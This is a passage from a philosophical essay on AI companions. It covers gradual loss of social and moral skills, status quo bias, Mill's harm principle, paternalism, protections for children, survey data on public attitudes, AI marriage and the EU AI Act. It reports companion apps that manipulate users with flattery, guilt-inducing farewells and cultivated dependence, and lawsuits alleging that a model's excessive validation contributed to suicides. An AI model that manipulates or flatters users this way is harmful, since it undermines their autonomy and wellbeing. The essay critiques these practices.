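She could check this by writing down what she wants to say before she sees a draft. If the drafts mostly put her own thoughts into better sentences, the assistant is doing what a secretary would do. If they keep adding reasons and feelings she hadn't thought of, she doesn't know how much of her view of the relationship comes from the AI, even though she knows it writes her messages. An assistant could make this less likely by asking her what happened and what she regrets before drafting an apology.

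On the facts given, the assistant hasn't wronged her. Her partner may have a complaint, though mainly against her. He probably takes an apology as a sign that she has thought about what she did, and if she has only approved a draft, he is mistaken. She could correct that by telling him how she writes her messages, and he might not mind.

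## Gradual encroachment and the defence of human capacities

Gradual encroachment is a large loss made up of steps that each seem acceptable at the time. In THE SLOW DRIFT, a person spends three years seeing friends less and talking with an AI more. Each message, product feature or change in values might seem fine on its own, but most people would be sorry to hear how the three years turned out. Some writers conclude that we should protect certain human practices without waiting for proof that any particular step does harm.

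### The argument, with a yearly count

The argument has three premises, an interim conclusion and a final one:

1. Each step is acceptable to the person who takes it.
2. She judges it with her attention, her feeling for others and her sense of what matters, and earlier steps have altered these capacities.
3. So if she judges the steps one at a time, she can miss a large total loss.
4. Practices that people protect in advance don't depend on how she judges each step.
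5. So people should protect some practices in advance.

Suppose the person in THE SLOW DRIFT is a woman whose diary shows how long she spends with friends. In the year before she began talking to the AI, she spent 400 hours with them. In the next three years she spent 300, 220 and 160. If the decline was steady, each week had less than two minutes less than the week before. She would worry if she lost more than 30% in a year, but the yearly losses are 25%, 27% and 27%. Writing h(n) for the hours in year n, her alarm goes off when

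h(n) < 0.7 × h(n − 1),

which never happens, although she has lost 60% of the hours by the end. If she had compared each year with the first, the alarm would have gone off when

h(n) < 0.7 × h(0) = 280,

which happens in the second year of the drift.

People can make this mistake even if their judgement never changes. In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that causes pain. He is paid $10,000 each time he turns it up by an amount too small to feel, but he can never turn it back down. Each increase seems worth taking, but he ends up in such agony that he would return all the money to be rid of it. Quinn advised choosing a sensible stopping point at the start and sticking to it.

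Quinn's man at least knows that he is in agony. The woman may look at the 400 hours in her diary and think that she used to waste a lot of time in pubs. The drift may have shaped that judgement, or her friends may really have been dull. A record of her hours corrects the comparison but doesn't show whether the missing hours were worth having, which is why the second premise matters.

The final conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone, because they show only that a loss could go unnoticed, which is true of almost any long change, good or bad. Choosing what to protect also takes judgement, and the people who choose have already been through other changes, though not this one. A case for protection therefore has to show that a particular capacity is valuable and hard to get back, and that protecting it doesn't require giving up too much.

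### Which capacities, and how people lose them

Pope Leo XIV takes up the danger in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical, or formal letter on Church teaching, about safeguarding the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. Paragraph 100 concerns the danger of losing the desire for human connection, and paragraphs 112 to 114 concern what people must not lose. Attention is a theme of paragraph 170, and a new colonialism is a theme of paragraph 178.

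Applied to relationships, the second premise means that losing the desire for company is worse than losing company. A man who misses his friends has a reason to call them, but he loses that reason if he stops wanting friends, and he may feel content without them.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's *Creating Capabilities* (2011) gives a secular account of what deserves protection. It lists ten things that a decent society must enable everyone to do or be. These include emotion, which covers being able to love, grieve and form attachments, and affiliation, which covers living with others and imagining their situation. Another is practical reason, the ability to form an idea of a good life and think critically about how to lead it. Nussbaum wants governments to secure these capabilities and leave adults free not to use them. For example, a person who is fasting may be as hungry as one who is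 starving, but has the option to eat.

This distinction is harder to apply to social abilities. Unlike a week of fasting, which doesn't make someone forget how to eat, ten years of avoiding people may leave someone no longer knowing how to be with them. If a capability fades when people don't use it, a society can't secure it just by keeping the option open.

Green's *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling* describes how such fading might happen. Moral deskilling is a loss of skill at making moral decisions from too little experience and practice. Green credits the idea to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who compared it to what happened to machinists when automation made their skills less valuable. People learn to be patient or to apologise well by practising repeatedly and seeing what happens. A woman who lets an AI assistant write her apologies may get less of this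 practice, even if every apology is good. Vallor didn't think the outcome was settled, because the same technologies could also help people develop moral skills.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns of a similar loss in whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to run them. A government that depends on taxes needs productive citizens, so it has a reason to educate them and listen to them. Governments that depend on oil revenue have less reason to do either. If AI did most of the work, many more governments might be in that position.

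Their account of culture bears most on companions. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so a custom that ruined the communities practising it tended to die out with them. This limited the harm that customs could do, though it didn't prevent it. AI systems can now write stories and slogans, choose which ones to spread and adapt them to each reader. In time they might also become a large part of the audience. A custom could then spread because machines pass it on easily, even if it harmed the people who lived by it.

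Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes presented itself as a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and later models were trained on the text. People could then get Sydney-like behaviour from other companies' models with a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues say the harm was small, but the character spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

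They also explain why people might hand over their social lives willingly. Most people can't get unlimited affection and patience from other people, and an AI can supply both cheaply. Societies take time to learn the dangers of a new technology, as they did with spam and social media. Once many people conduct their social lives through AI, it also becomes harder for others not to. For example, if one member of a five-person quiz team starts staying at home with an AI, the others can carry on, but if a second does the same, the team may fold. The remaining three then lose their Thursday evenings together, though none of them chose an AI over their friends.

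This is a theory about the future, and Kulveit and colleagues have no example of a society where the process is complete. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. THE SLOW DRIFT doesn't depend on that assumption, since existing chatbots are good enough to cause it. The analogy with oil states is also imperfect, because a company that sells AI companions still needs human customers, though it can collect their subscriptions whether or not they have any friends.

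### Writing and the novel

An argument against gradual change might count against every new medium. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, King Thamus predicted that writing would weaken memory, and he was partly right, since few people today can recite an epic. Readers found each book useful, and people never collectively decided to give up recitation. The first three steps of the encroachment argument fit this history fairly well.

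But if the Greeks had restricted writing to protect memory, they would have made a terrible mistake. A more sensible approach would have been to allow writing and have children learn some poems by heart, as many schools still do. Writing also left people able to see what they had lost, and we know about Thamus's complaint because Plato wrote it down.

A defender of the argument could reply that we approve of writing only because it formed our minds. That may be so, but if approval after a change never counts, we could never show that any change was good. We can look for evidence that depends less on our tastes. Literate people can still see why a trained memory is worth having, and can memorise a long poem if they make the effort. It would be similarly reassuring if heavy users of AI companions could still see the point of friends, and could make new ones when they tried.

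The novel is a different kind of counterexample, because it may have strengthened a capacity that critics expected it to ruin. Eighteenth-century moralists feared that novels would fill young readers with false ideas about love. The historian Lynn Hunt argues in *Inventing Human Rights* (2007) that novels such as Samuel Richardson's *Pamela*, about a servant girl, taught readers to sympathise with people outside their own class. Novels do this by making readers imagine somebody else's troubles. An AI companion may give its user less practice at this because it usually attends to her own troubles, although a developer could build one that asks about the feelings of other people in her life. To apply the argument to a new technology, then, we need to know whether it makes people use the capacity in question or does the work for them.

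### Is the argument status quo bias?

People often prefer things as they are for no good reason. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. When researchers offered them six combinations of reliability and price, 60.2% of the customers with a reliable supply and 58.3% of those with an unreliable supply preferred what they had. Fewer than 6% of either group chose what the other group had. It is hard to believe that both groups just happened to have the service that suited them.

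Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce some quantity has to explain why the present amount is better than anything nearby. A quantity can take many values and only a few of them are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if we were at one already. They used the test to defend making people more intelligent, since most people who oppose that wouldn't want to make anyone less intelligent either.

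A critic of AI companions can often pass Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. He thinks it would be bad if people became worse at sustaining friendships but good if they became better at it, so he isn't claiming that the present level is ideal. Bostrom and Ord accept that such a position may pass, and give the example of the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement because it gives parents more control over what their children are like, and who seems to think parents already have too much. The critic would find it harder to pass if he objected to any further use of AI for comfort but also thought that people in 2026 used exactly the right amount.

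He could still defend the present amount by appealing to risk. If the gains from a change are small and the possible losses are very large, it can be prudent to keep the present amount even when it is probably not the best one. Bostrom and Ord reply that a change may also have good unknown effects, and that the bad ones are often easier to imagine. This reply is less convincing when a change might damage people's ability to notice that it has gone wrong, because they would then be less likely to reverse it.

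An appeal to human nature, such as the claim that evolution fitted us for human company, is a weaker reason to leave our social lives alone. Bostrom and Ord point out that evolution also gave us a sweet tooth, which was useful when sugar was scarce and is harmful now that chocolate bars are everywhere. An appetite for sympathy might be similar. It did little harm when sympathy came only from people with limited patience, but we can't infer from that how much we should accept from a machine.

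Bostrom and Ord also propose a stronger version, the Double Reversal Test. They imagine that a poison in the water will make everybody less intelligent, and that people take a permanent gene therapy that cancels the effect. Years later the poison disappears, so people will end up more intelligent than they were at the start. Nobody would put poison back in the water to prevent this. If so, they argue, the therapy would have been a good idea even without the poison.

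We can build a similar case for AI companions, in which an epidemic keeps people at home for two years and the government gives everyone a companion to make up for the lost company. Most of us would say the government shouldn't take the companions away when the epidemic ends, which suggests that it would have been good to hand them out even without an epidemic.

Unlike the gene therapy, which adds to people's intelligence whatever else they do, a companion can take the place of human company, so the total amount of company people have may not rise when the epidemic ends. If people go back to their friends and use the companion as an extra, the test supports keeping companions. If they stay at home, we might still let them keep the companions, but we would also want to know whether they had lost the habit of going out. The test works for a single quantity, but this case involves two, the amount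 of company people have and their ability to find it for themselves.

In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlook one way of answering it. Others defend status quo bias itself. Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) describes a preference for keeping a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something more valuable. We may value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its relation to us. Nebel's *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* argues that this attitude could make some status quo bias fully rational.

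Cohen's idea fits friendship best, as Kolodny's point about shared history suggests. So the woman in THE SLOW DRIFT may have a reason to keep her own friends even if the AI is better company. The idea gives less support for protecting friendship in general. A child who grows up with AI companions and never makes a close friend hasn't given up any particular friendship, so we need a reason to think she is missing something.

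### Not only what machines can't do

Defending friendship and moral judgement because they are distinctively human is a weak argument if that means machines can't do them, since the argument would fail once machines could. The list of things only humans can do gets shorter as AI improves. Chess was on it until a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which readers couldn't tell AI poems from human ones and rated the AI poems more favourably.

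Machines being bad at an activity is also a poor reason to value it, even while that remains true. Machines are bad at folding fitted sheets, but nobody thinks this makes folding them an important part of human life. People also value activities that machines do better. They took no less pleasure in chess after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and runners still enter marathons although cars are faster.

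A better reason is that some capacities are worth exercising ourselves, whatever machines can do. To find them, we can imagine a machine doing the job perfectly and ask whether anything would be missing. Nothing would be missing if it did my tax return, but having it mourn my father for me would defeat the purpose, which was for me to mourn him. Similarly, even if a machine could pick a better career for me than I could, my life would be less my own if it made every such choice.

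Vallor makes a related point in *Carebots and Caregivers*, an article on robots that look after old, sick or disabled people. She argues that philosophers had asked how such robots would affect the people receiving care, but had neglected the value that caring may have for those who give it. A son who nurses his mother may become more patient and learn what she is afraid of. If a robot does all the nursing, his mother may be just as comfortable, but he misses the chance to grow and to know her better.

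Vallor says only that we should weigh the value of caring to the carer alongside the effects on the person receiving care. That doesn't require the son to do all the nursing. Care can also exhaust people, and families have often expected daughters to give up a life of their own to provide it. A robot that lifts his mother out of bed might leave him with more energy to sit and talk to her.

People also disagree about which activities are worth doing themselves. A keen gardener would resent a robot that grew perfect roses, while her neighbour would be grateful for it. A society that protected everything somebody enjoys would protect too much. The strongest candidates for protection are the capacities people use to decide which activities matter to them, including the ability to pay attention, care about other people and judge what is worth doing. The gardener and her neighbour both need these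 capacities to form their views and to change them.

### Star navigation and knowing what matters

Sharma and colleagues used star navigation as their example of a skill people can safely lose. A sailor who relies on GPS still decides for himself where to go, and if the GPS fails, he knows he is lost.

People can also relearn navigation when they see a need for it. The US Naval Academy dropped its course on celestial navigation in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because officers worried about attacks on GPS. The Navy had let the skill lapse but could still judge whether it needed the skill.

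Losing the ability to tell what matters is different. A person uses that ability to choose his goals, so a machine that takes it over does more than help him reach them faster. He also needs this ability in order to notice that he has lost it. If his AI suggests that he skip his brother's wedding because weddings tire him, he may think this sensible, and he won't sense that anything is missing.

Nobody loses this ability all at once, and most people who ask a chatbot for advice don't lose it at all. A woman who asks whether to take a job abroad may come away with a clearer idea of what she wants. The danger is greatest when she hands over both the decision and the standards for making it. The *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan on moral automation from the Australian National University, explains why occasional hard decisions may then be a problem. The better an automatic system is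 at easy cases, the less practice people get for the hard ones, where it fails and they need a lot of skill. Someone who has let an AI settle every small quarrel with her husband may have to manage without its help when he says he wants to leave.

### Evidence of deskilling

The best evidence that people lose skills to AI concerns technical work. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors whose clinics had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found such growths in 22.4% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. The researchers didn't assign doctors to use AI at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. The finding also may not extend to emotional skills such as noticing that a friend is unhappy, which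 are very different from spotting a growth on a screen.

Evidence about social skills is older and concerns other technologies. Sara Konrath and colleagues reported in 2011 that American college students described themselves as less empathic than students had in the late 1970s, and many people blamed screens. A later update by Konrath found that empathy had been rising again since about 2008, as smartphones spread. In a 2014 study, Yalda Uhls and colleagues sent 51 children aged about 11 to 13 to an outdoor camp without screens. After five days, the campers had improved more at reading emotions from faces and silent scenes than 54 similar children who stayed at school. The constant company at camp may have caused the improvement. If so, the result suggests that these skills recover quickly with practice.

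There is even less evidence for AI companions. The flattery experiments by Cheng and colleagues measured a change of mind after one conversation, not the loss of a skill. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues was too short to detect a drift that takes three years. To detect deskilling, researchers would have to test the social abilities of heavy and light users directly, for instance by having them comfort a stranger or settle a disagreement, and repeat the test over several years. Until somebody does this, moral deskilling by companions is a reasonable hypothesis with little direct support, which is enough to justify minor precautions but not burdensome ones.

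### What protection would consist of

The easiest way to avoid losing a skill is to keep practising it. In 2013, American aviation regulators encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could wear down their skills. A woman who likes an AI assistant's help with messages could similarly write the difficult ones herself. The practice has to include cases that matter, because writing routine messages unaided won't teach her how to apologise.

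Reserved settings are times or tasks that people keep for each other. A family might keep phones away from dinner, and a hospital might require a doctor to give a patient bad news in person. Such a rule saves people from having to decide each time, when using a device is usually easier. It only helps if other people are present, however, and a widower who lives alone would spend an evening without AI by himself.

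Periodic review compares the present with a baseline recorded before the change. For a person, the baseline could be a diary of how they spent their hours, with a note on why those hours mattered. For a society, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how common and how deep relationships between people and AI become, and how much widely consumed culture people still create. They admit that researchers don't yet know how to distinguish AI that adds to human abilities from AI that displaces human influence. They also expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value people give up under a limit, the more reason they have to get around it. Asking the state to defend human culture could backfire by giving the state more power over what people think.

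These are reasons to keep the protected set small and open to change. Some old practices deserve to disappear, such as the expectation that an unmarried daughter will nurse her parents. But if people can drop a protected practice the moment it feels pointless, its protection still depends on their judgement at each step. A delay before dropping it helps, and so does the opinion of someone who hasn't been through the same change.

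The woman in THE SLOW DRIFT could have done most of this for herself. Suppose that before the drift began, she had written down that she spent about eight hours a week with friends, that Thursday dinners were the best part, and that she would reread the note every January. At the first review, she finds that she spent only 300 hours with them that year, or about six a week. If she misses her friends, she can ring them. If she no longer sees the point of Thursdays, she could ask her sister what she thinks, and go to the dinners for two more months before giving them up. If they still bore her after that, she has better grounds for thinking the friends were dull.

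## Consent, paternalism and the protection of children

When New York repealed its law against adultery in November 2024, few people concluded that adultery had become acceptable. A companion app that flatters its users or plays on their loneliness may likewise be wrong even if it shouldn't be illegal. Before we ban something objectionable, we need to know that the ban would do more good than harm and that the reason for it justifies the state's use of force.

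### The harm principle and adults' intimate lives

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to other people. Philosophers call this the harm principle. If we think a man is wasting his life, we may reason or plead with him, but his own good doesn't entitle us to force him to stop. Mill applied this to the pressure of public opinion as well as legal penalties. He thought people should be free to follow their own tastes even if others find their conduct "foolish, perverse, or wrong".

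A liberal can argue that a woman who says she loves a chatbot is deciding about her own feelings and her own evenings. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) gives two reasons that liberals offer for not interfering in such decisions. The first is that allowing paternalism tends to do more harm than good in the long run. In this case, officials would have to judge a relationship they know little about. The second is that paternalism violates a person's right to run her own life, whatever the results, so this objection would apply even if the officials were right about her.

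An opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) argues that chatbots are unlikely to replace human romance widely, because most people want at least the illusion that their partner desires them too. But companion apps are good at creating that illusion, so this is a weak reason to expect that few people will want one.

### Grounds for limits

The company that runs an app can't claim the same freedom as its user, because the company acts on someone else. For Mill, conduct that affects other people is protected only if they take part with "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent".

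A woman who signs up for an AI companion has agreed to talk to it, but unless somebody told her about it, she hasn't agreed to a clingy farewell that the company kept because it stops people from leaving. Thakker (2025) notes that journalists keep meeting users who never intended to form such a deep relationship with their companion. Few people plan to fall in love, so the lack of intention doesn't invalidate her consent. But on the first day she agreed to an app to chat with, and that tells us little about what she would accept now.

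Dependence weakens consent in a different way. Mill respected voluntary choices partly because they are evidence that people find what they choose desirable, or at least endurable. If someone stays with an app because she can't bear to leave, her staying is poor evidence of either. Mill also thought people should not be able to sell themselves into slavery, because they would give up the freedom that gives us a reason to respect their choices. A subscription is nothing like slavery, but Mill doubted that any agreement, except perhaps one about money, should be impossible to withdraw from. His view supports rules that make leaving easier, such as simple cancellation and a right to keep a copy of one's conversations.

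A strong attachment to an AI companion doesn't prove that the user's choice is involuntary, since happy marriages are hard to leave too. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope accuses the philosopher Joel Feinberg of stretching the idea of an involuntary choice until it justified overriding voluntary ones, and critics of AI companions could do the same if they treat every strong attachment as proof. Dependence is a better ground for interference when the user wants to stop and can't, or when the company cultivated the dependence to keep her paying.

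Users can also harm other people, for example by neglecting their children. Mill thought that a man whose drinking leaves him unable to support his family should answer for failing them, not for drinking. Similarly, a father who ignores his children to talk to an AI should answer for neglect, as he would if he ignored them to play golf. His wife may be badly hurt if he falls in love with the AI, but the law wouldn't stop him from leaving her for a person.

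As with the quiz team, harmless choices can also add up to a loss that nobody chose. Suppose ten people belong to a club, and each values an evening there at one point for every other member who comes. When everyone comes, each scores 9. Then six of them acquire AI companions and value an evening at home at 10, while the other four value one at only 4. The six stay at home. The remaining four would each meet only three people, so they stay at home too. The club's total falls from 90 to

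6 × 10 + 4 × 4 = 76,

although all ten did what was best for themselves.

Under the harm principle, the four have no claim against the six, because nobody has a right to other people's company. A ban would revive the club only by making the six go out for the sake of the four. But if the council paid for a dinner that each member valued at 2 points, a full club would be worth 11 points to each of them, and all ten would have a reason to come. Collective effects are therefore a better argument for spending money on human company than for restricting AI.

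### Soft paternalism, hard paternalism and perfectionism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains two kinds of paternalism with an example adapted from Mill. A man is about to walk across a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks we may sometimes stop him even then.

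Perfectionism is the view that some ways of living are better than others and that the state should promote them. A perfectionist might discourage romance with AI because she thinks human love is part of a good life, even if the user is content and comes to no harm. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, distinguishes judgements that are mistaken by a standard within the person's own outlook from those mistaken only by an outside standard. A man who longs to marry but spends every evening with an app may be failing by his own standards, while a contented hermit who does the same is failing only by someone else's.

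| Reason for acting | Disclosure | Limits on design | Age limits | Ban for adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft paternalism | Yes | Yes, for features that exploit ignorance or make leaving hard | Yes | No, though perhaps a pause to check that the user understands |
| Hard paternalism | Yes, but it may not be enough | Yes, even for harmful features that informed users want | Yes | Yes, if the harm is serious enough |
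| Perfectionism | Yes, possibly with advice to seek human company | Yes, in favour of designs that encourage friendship | Yes | Possibly, though funding clubs and visitors would promote the same good without force |

Soft paternalism is enough to justify most of the proposed measures, so people who disagree about the good life can still agree on much regulation. Justifying a ban for adults takes hard paternalism, and a hard paternalist would have to show that companions seriously harm many of their users. But the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found no detectable effect on emotional health from a warmer AI.

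*Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (Cheong, 2026) mentions eight lawsuits alleging that excessive validation by OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed to suicides and mental health crises. If the allegations are true, they are a strong reason to change such models and make companies pay for the harm. They are a weaker reason to ban AI companions for everyone, because that would also hurt people. When a change to GPT-4o led one woman's "AI husband" to reject her after ten months, she wrote that she couldn't stop crying.

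### Restricting sellers instead of users

Mill thought the state had to tolerate gambling, but he couldn't decide whether it should allow people to keep gambling-houses. The keeper makes his living by encouraging others to gamble, so his advice is not impartial. But it seemed odd to Mill to punish the keeper and let the gambler go free.

Mill was more certain about alcohol. Dealers profit when their customers drink too much, and he thought this justified restrictions on dealers that would otherwise violate their liberty. He rejected taxes meant to make drink harder to get and limits on the number of pubs meant to reduce temptation, because these penalise moderate drinkers and treat adults as children.

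The same distinction applies to AI companions. A rule against making users feel guilty when they say goodbye restricts the company and takes away nothing users are likely to want, while a daily time limit for adults restricts the users themselves. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model for legislators, takes the first approach. It would hold companies responsible for harmful chatbots, as manufacturers already are for faulty airbags, without outlawing the chatbots.

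Restrictions on sellers can still restrict users. If companies stop offering AI companions because they fear lawsuits, users lose them just as they would under a state ban. Some people will also avoid the rules by running a freely available model on their own computers. Mill wanted people to be free to gamble in their own homes, and the same reasoning suggests leaving these users alone, even though the rules then won't protect everybody.

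### Why children are a different case

Mill applied his principle only to adults. Children, he wrote, "must be protected against their own actions". One reason is that they know less, but even a well-informed child differs from an adult, who can judge a change in her values by other values she already holds. An eight-year-old is still forming his. If he grows up with an AI companion that is always patient and never needs anything, he may be satisfied with his friendships at 25 because the companion helped to set his standards. We can't check that satisfaction against his earlier views, because at eight he hardly had any on the subject.

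Parents also shape children's values without the children's endorsement, so the lack of endorsement can't be the whole objection to AI doing so. But parents usually hope their child will one day manage without them. Grandparents, teachers and friends also influence the child, and may notice if something is wrong at home. A company that earns money from return visits gains if the child never outgrows its product. Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that adults should keep important choices open until the child can make them. Someone who reaches adulthood without having learned to make friends has fewer such choices.

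Children have also had less practice than adults at getting on with people. A child who spends three years with an AI instead of friends may never acquire the social habits that an adult could return to afterwards. This fear is reasonable but unproven, since nobody has followed children with AI companions for long enough to find out. Precaution is less of a burden on children than on adults, because an age limit only postpones a choice. But a gay teenager in a hostile family may have nobody else to confide in, and a website can't check children's ages without checking adults' ages too.

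Limits that loosen with age would reduce these drawbacks. Companies could be free to offer homework help to pupils of any age but forbidden to sell romantic chatbots to minors. *As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action* (Gioino, 2026) reports on a New York ban on chatbots that act as a child's romantic partner. A parent's permission shouldn't be enough to lift such a ban. Mill complained that people treat a father's power over his children as part of his own liberty, when it is power over somebody else.

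Mill's use of this exception shows how people can abuse it. He extended it to whole societies he considered immature, and thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it improved them. Someone who calls adult users childish to deny them a say makes a similar mistake.

### Freedom of thought, mental integrity and cognitive liberty

Some critics argue that manipulative AI violates human rights. Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes freedom of thought, which lawyers generally regard as absolute, meaning that a state may limit how people act on their beliefs but may never punish them for what they think. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects mental integrity alongside physical integrity. In *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), the law professor Nita Farahany defends a newer proposal, cognitive liberty, as a right to self-determination over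 our brains and mental experiences.

Drugging a prisoner to change his opinions would violate his right to freedom of thought. That right is absolute, meaning it allows no exceptions, so it can't cover ordinary persuasion without forbidding every sermon and election leaflet. In a 2021 report to the United Nations, Ahmed Shaheed, then its special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, suggested judging whether an influence violates the right by considering whether the person consented, whether the influence was concealed and how unequal the parties were.

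Philosophers ask much the same questions about manipulation, so calling something a rights violation doesn't tell us where legitimate influence ends. Once we have found that boundary, the term matters because states have a duty to protect people's rights and can't excuse a violation by pointing to a company's profits. A government that secretly used AI companions to change its citizens' politics would plausibly be violating their rights. The hint of a confession in THE FAREWELL may be manipulative, but it is too minor to be a human rights violation. An AI that persuades people with true and relevant reasons doesn't violate their rights, however effective it is.

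These rights can also protect users from the state. Farahany's concept of cognitive liberty includes the freedom to use technology to alter one's own mind. The smoker in THE COACH could appeal to that freedom if a legislator tried to ban harsh coaching.

### What people find acceptable

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 people in the United States about 100 ways of using or treating AI. The sample matched the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant saw 12 items, so about 70 people judged each one. For each item, participants first ticked which of five qualities applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability), then rated how acceptable the item was from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

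Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant. A romantic relationship with an AI through voice or text scored 2.11, and one with a robot scored 1.89, about the same as letting an AI sentence criminals without human review. But relying on AI for emotional support in a crisis scored 4.25, just above the midpoint of the scale. People accepted automatic replies to social invitations (4.43) much more readily than letting an AI decide which friends to keep (2.21).

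The five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability between items. Some of that may reflect people ticking the bad qualities for anything they disliked. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this by giving equal weight to people who approved and people who disapproved, the qualities still predicted 46.6%. For personal uses of AI, their formula for acceptability is

3.90 − 1.04 × risky + 2.72 × beneficial − 1.16 × dishonest − 1.59 × unnatural − 0.11 × reduces accountability,

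where each quality is the share of people who ticked it. This gives about 2.4 for romance by voice or text and 4.2 for emotional support. More than half of the difference comes from benefit, which 62% saw in emotional support but only 23% saw in romance. Unnaturalness accounts for just over a quarter. So people don't seem to reject AI romance only because they find it strange.

When so many people object to something, they may have noticed a real problem, and legislators need to know which rules the public will accept. But the study doesn't show that AI romance is wrong, let alone that the state should ban it. Participants could have meant that it was immoral, foolish or merely distasteful when they called it "unacceptable", and the researchers didn't ask what the law should be. Hardly any participants had tried such a relationship. People with more experience of a particular use of AI generally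 found it more acceptable, perhaps because they had learned something or because only people who approved had tried it.

Public opinion can also be badly wrong. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, compared with 94% in 2021.

### Marrying an AI

A state can tolerate a relationship without recognising it, which means leaving people alone in it but giving it no legal consequences. A woman can already hold a wedding with her chatbot, and *People Are 'Marrying' Chatbots. These Lawmakers Want to Stop Them* (Parham, 2026) describes a website that sells a "certificate of commitment" for $15. No such marriage has legal force in the United States, and several state legislators want to keep it that way. A bill pending in Ohio, which Gizmodo quotes, would make any attempt to marry an AI "void", withholding recognition without punishing anyone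 for the wedding.

Some of the legislators' arguments against marriage between people and AI resemble those once made against gay marriage. Joe Nicola, a state senator in Missouri, asks what would stop people from marrying an animal or a tree if they could marry an AI. Marriage requires two parties who can consent. Same-sex couples meet that condition, but we have no good evidence that a chatbot can.

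Cheong makes a better case against recognition and sets toleration aside. She imagines Brad, an ageing novelist who has lived for decades with Amer, an AI far more capable and reliable than any today. He wants Amer to make medical decisions for him, help raise his adopted nephew and keep their conversations out of court. Cheong argues that the state should still not let them marry. Marriage joins two families, and Amer has none. Amer can't leave, so Brad has a subscription rather than a partner who chooses to stay. And the company that runs Amer could change her personality, read their conversations or shut her down.

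The point about families isn't decisive, since two orphans may marry. Cheong replies that they would still have friends and neighbours who expect them to look after each other, but the law doesn't require a couple to have friends or neighbours. Her point about the company is stronger. If Amer could decide whether Brad receives further treatment, a company that profits from keeping him as a customer would have power over that decision. This would be a problem even if Amer loved him. Brad could run Amer on his own computer, but Cheong notes that the original developers' choices would remain in the model.

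The law can refuse to recognize marriage to an AI companion and still grant some legal protections. Shawn Bayern, a law professor whom Parham interviewed, suggests considering one right at a time and asking whom it would help or hurt. Colorado already allows something similar between two people, who can use a form to choose which rights to grant each other, such as hospital visits or inheritance. Cheong would protect a user's conversations with a companion because they are so private, whether or not the two are married. She also suggests that a power of attorney could partly meet Brad's wish for Amer to make medical decisions, but that would bring back the problem of the company's influence. Brad would do better to appoint a human and ask them to consult Amer about what Brad would have wanted.

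### The widower's right to choose

The old man in THE WIDOWER is an adult whose nightly conversations harm nobody else, so by Mill's harm principle, nobody may force him to stop. If he doesn't know what the company trained the AI to do, that is a reason to tell him, not to take the AI away. He depends on it heavily, but there is no sign that he wants to stop and can't.

His preference may have adapted to his loneliness, which is a reason to offer him company, but neither that nor his old age is a reason to override his choice. If he developed dementia and could no longer understand what the AI was, somebody would have to decide for him, and they might well let him keep it.

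A lonely man's right to confide in an AI without being stopped doesn't oblige a company to run the service forever. But Mill thought that a person who encourages someone to rely on him takes on new obligations, even if the law doesn't enforce them. A company that invites the man to confide in its product every night encourages him to rely on it, so it owes him more than it owes someone who occasionally asks for a recipe.

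If his council offers him regular phone calls from a person and he still prefers the AI after a month of them, the council should let him keep using it.

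## Where laws and developers draw the line

The EU, China and two American states have rules that could apply to companion apps. The rules differ most in whether a regulator must show that an app harmed somebody before acting.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

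Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban can apply even if the system uses no manipulative technique, but the system must still distort behaviour and the harm must be significant.

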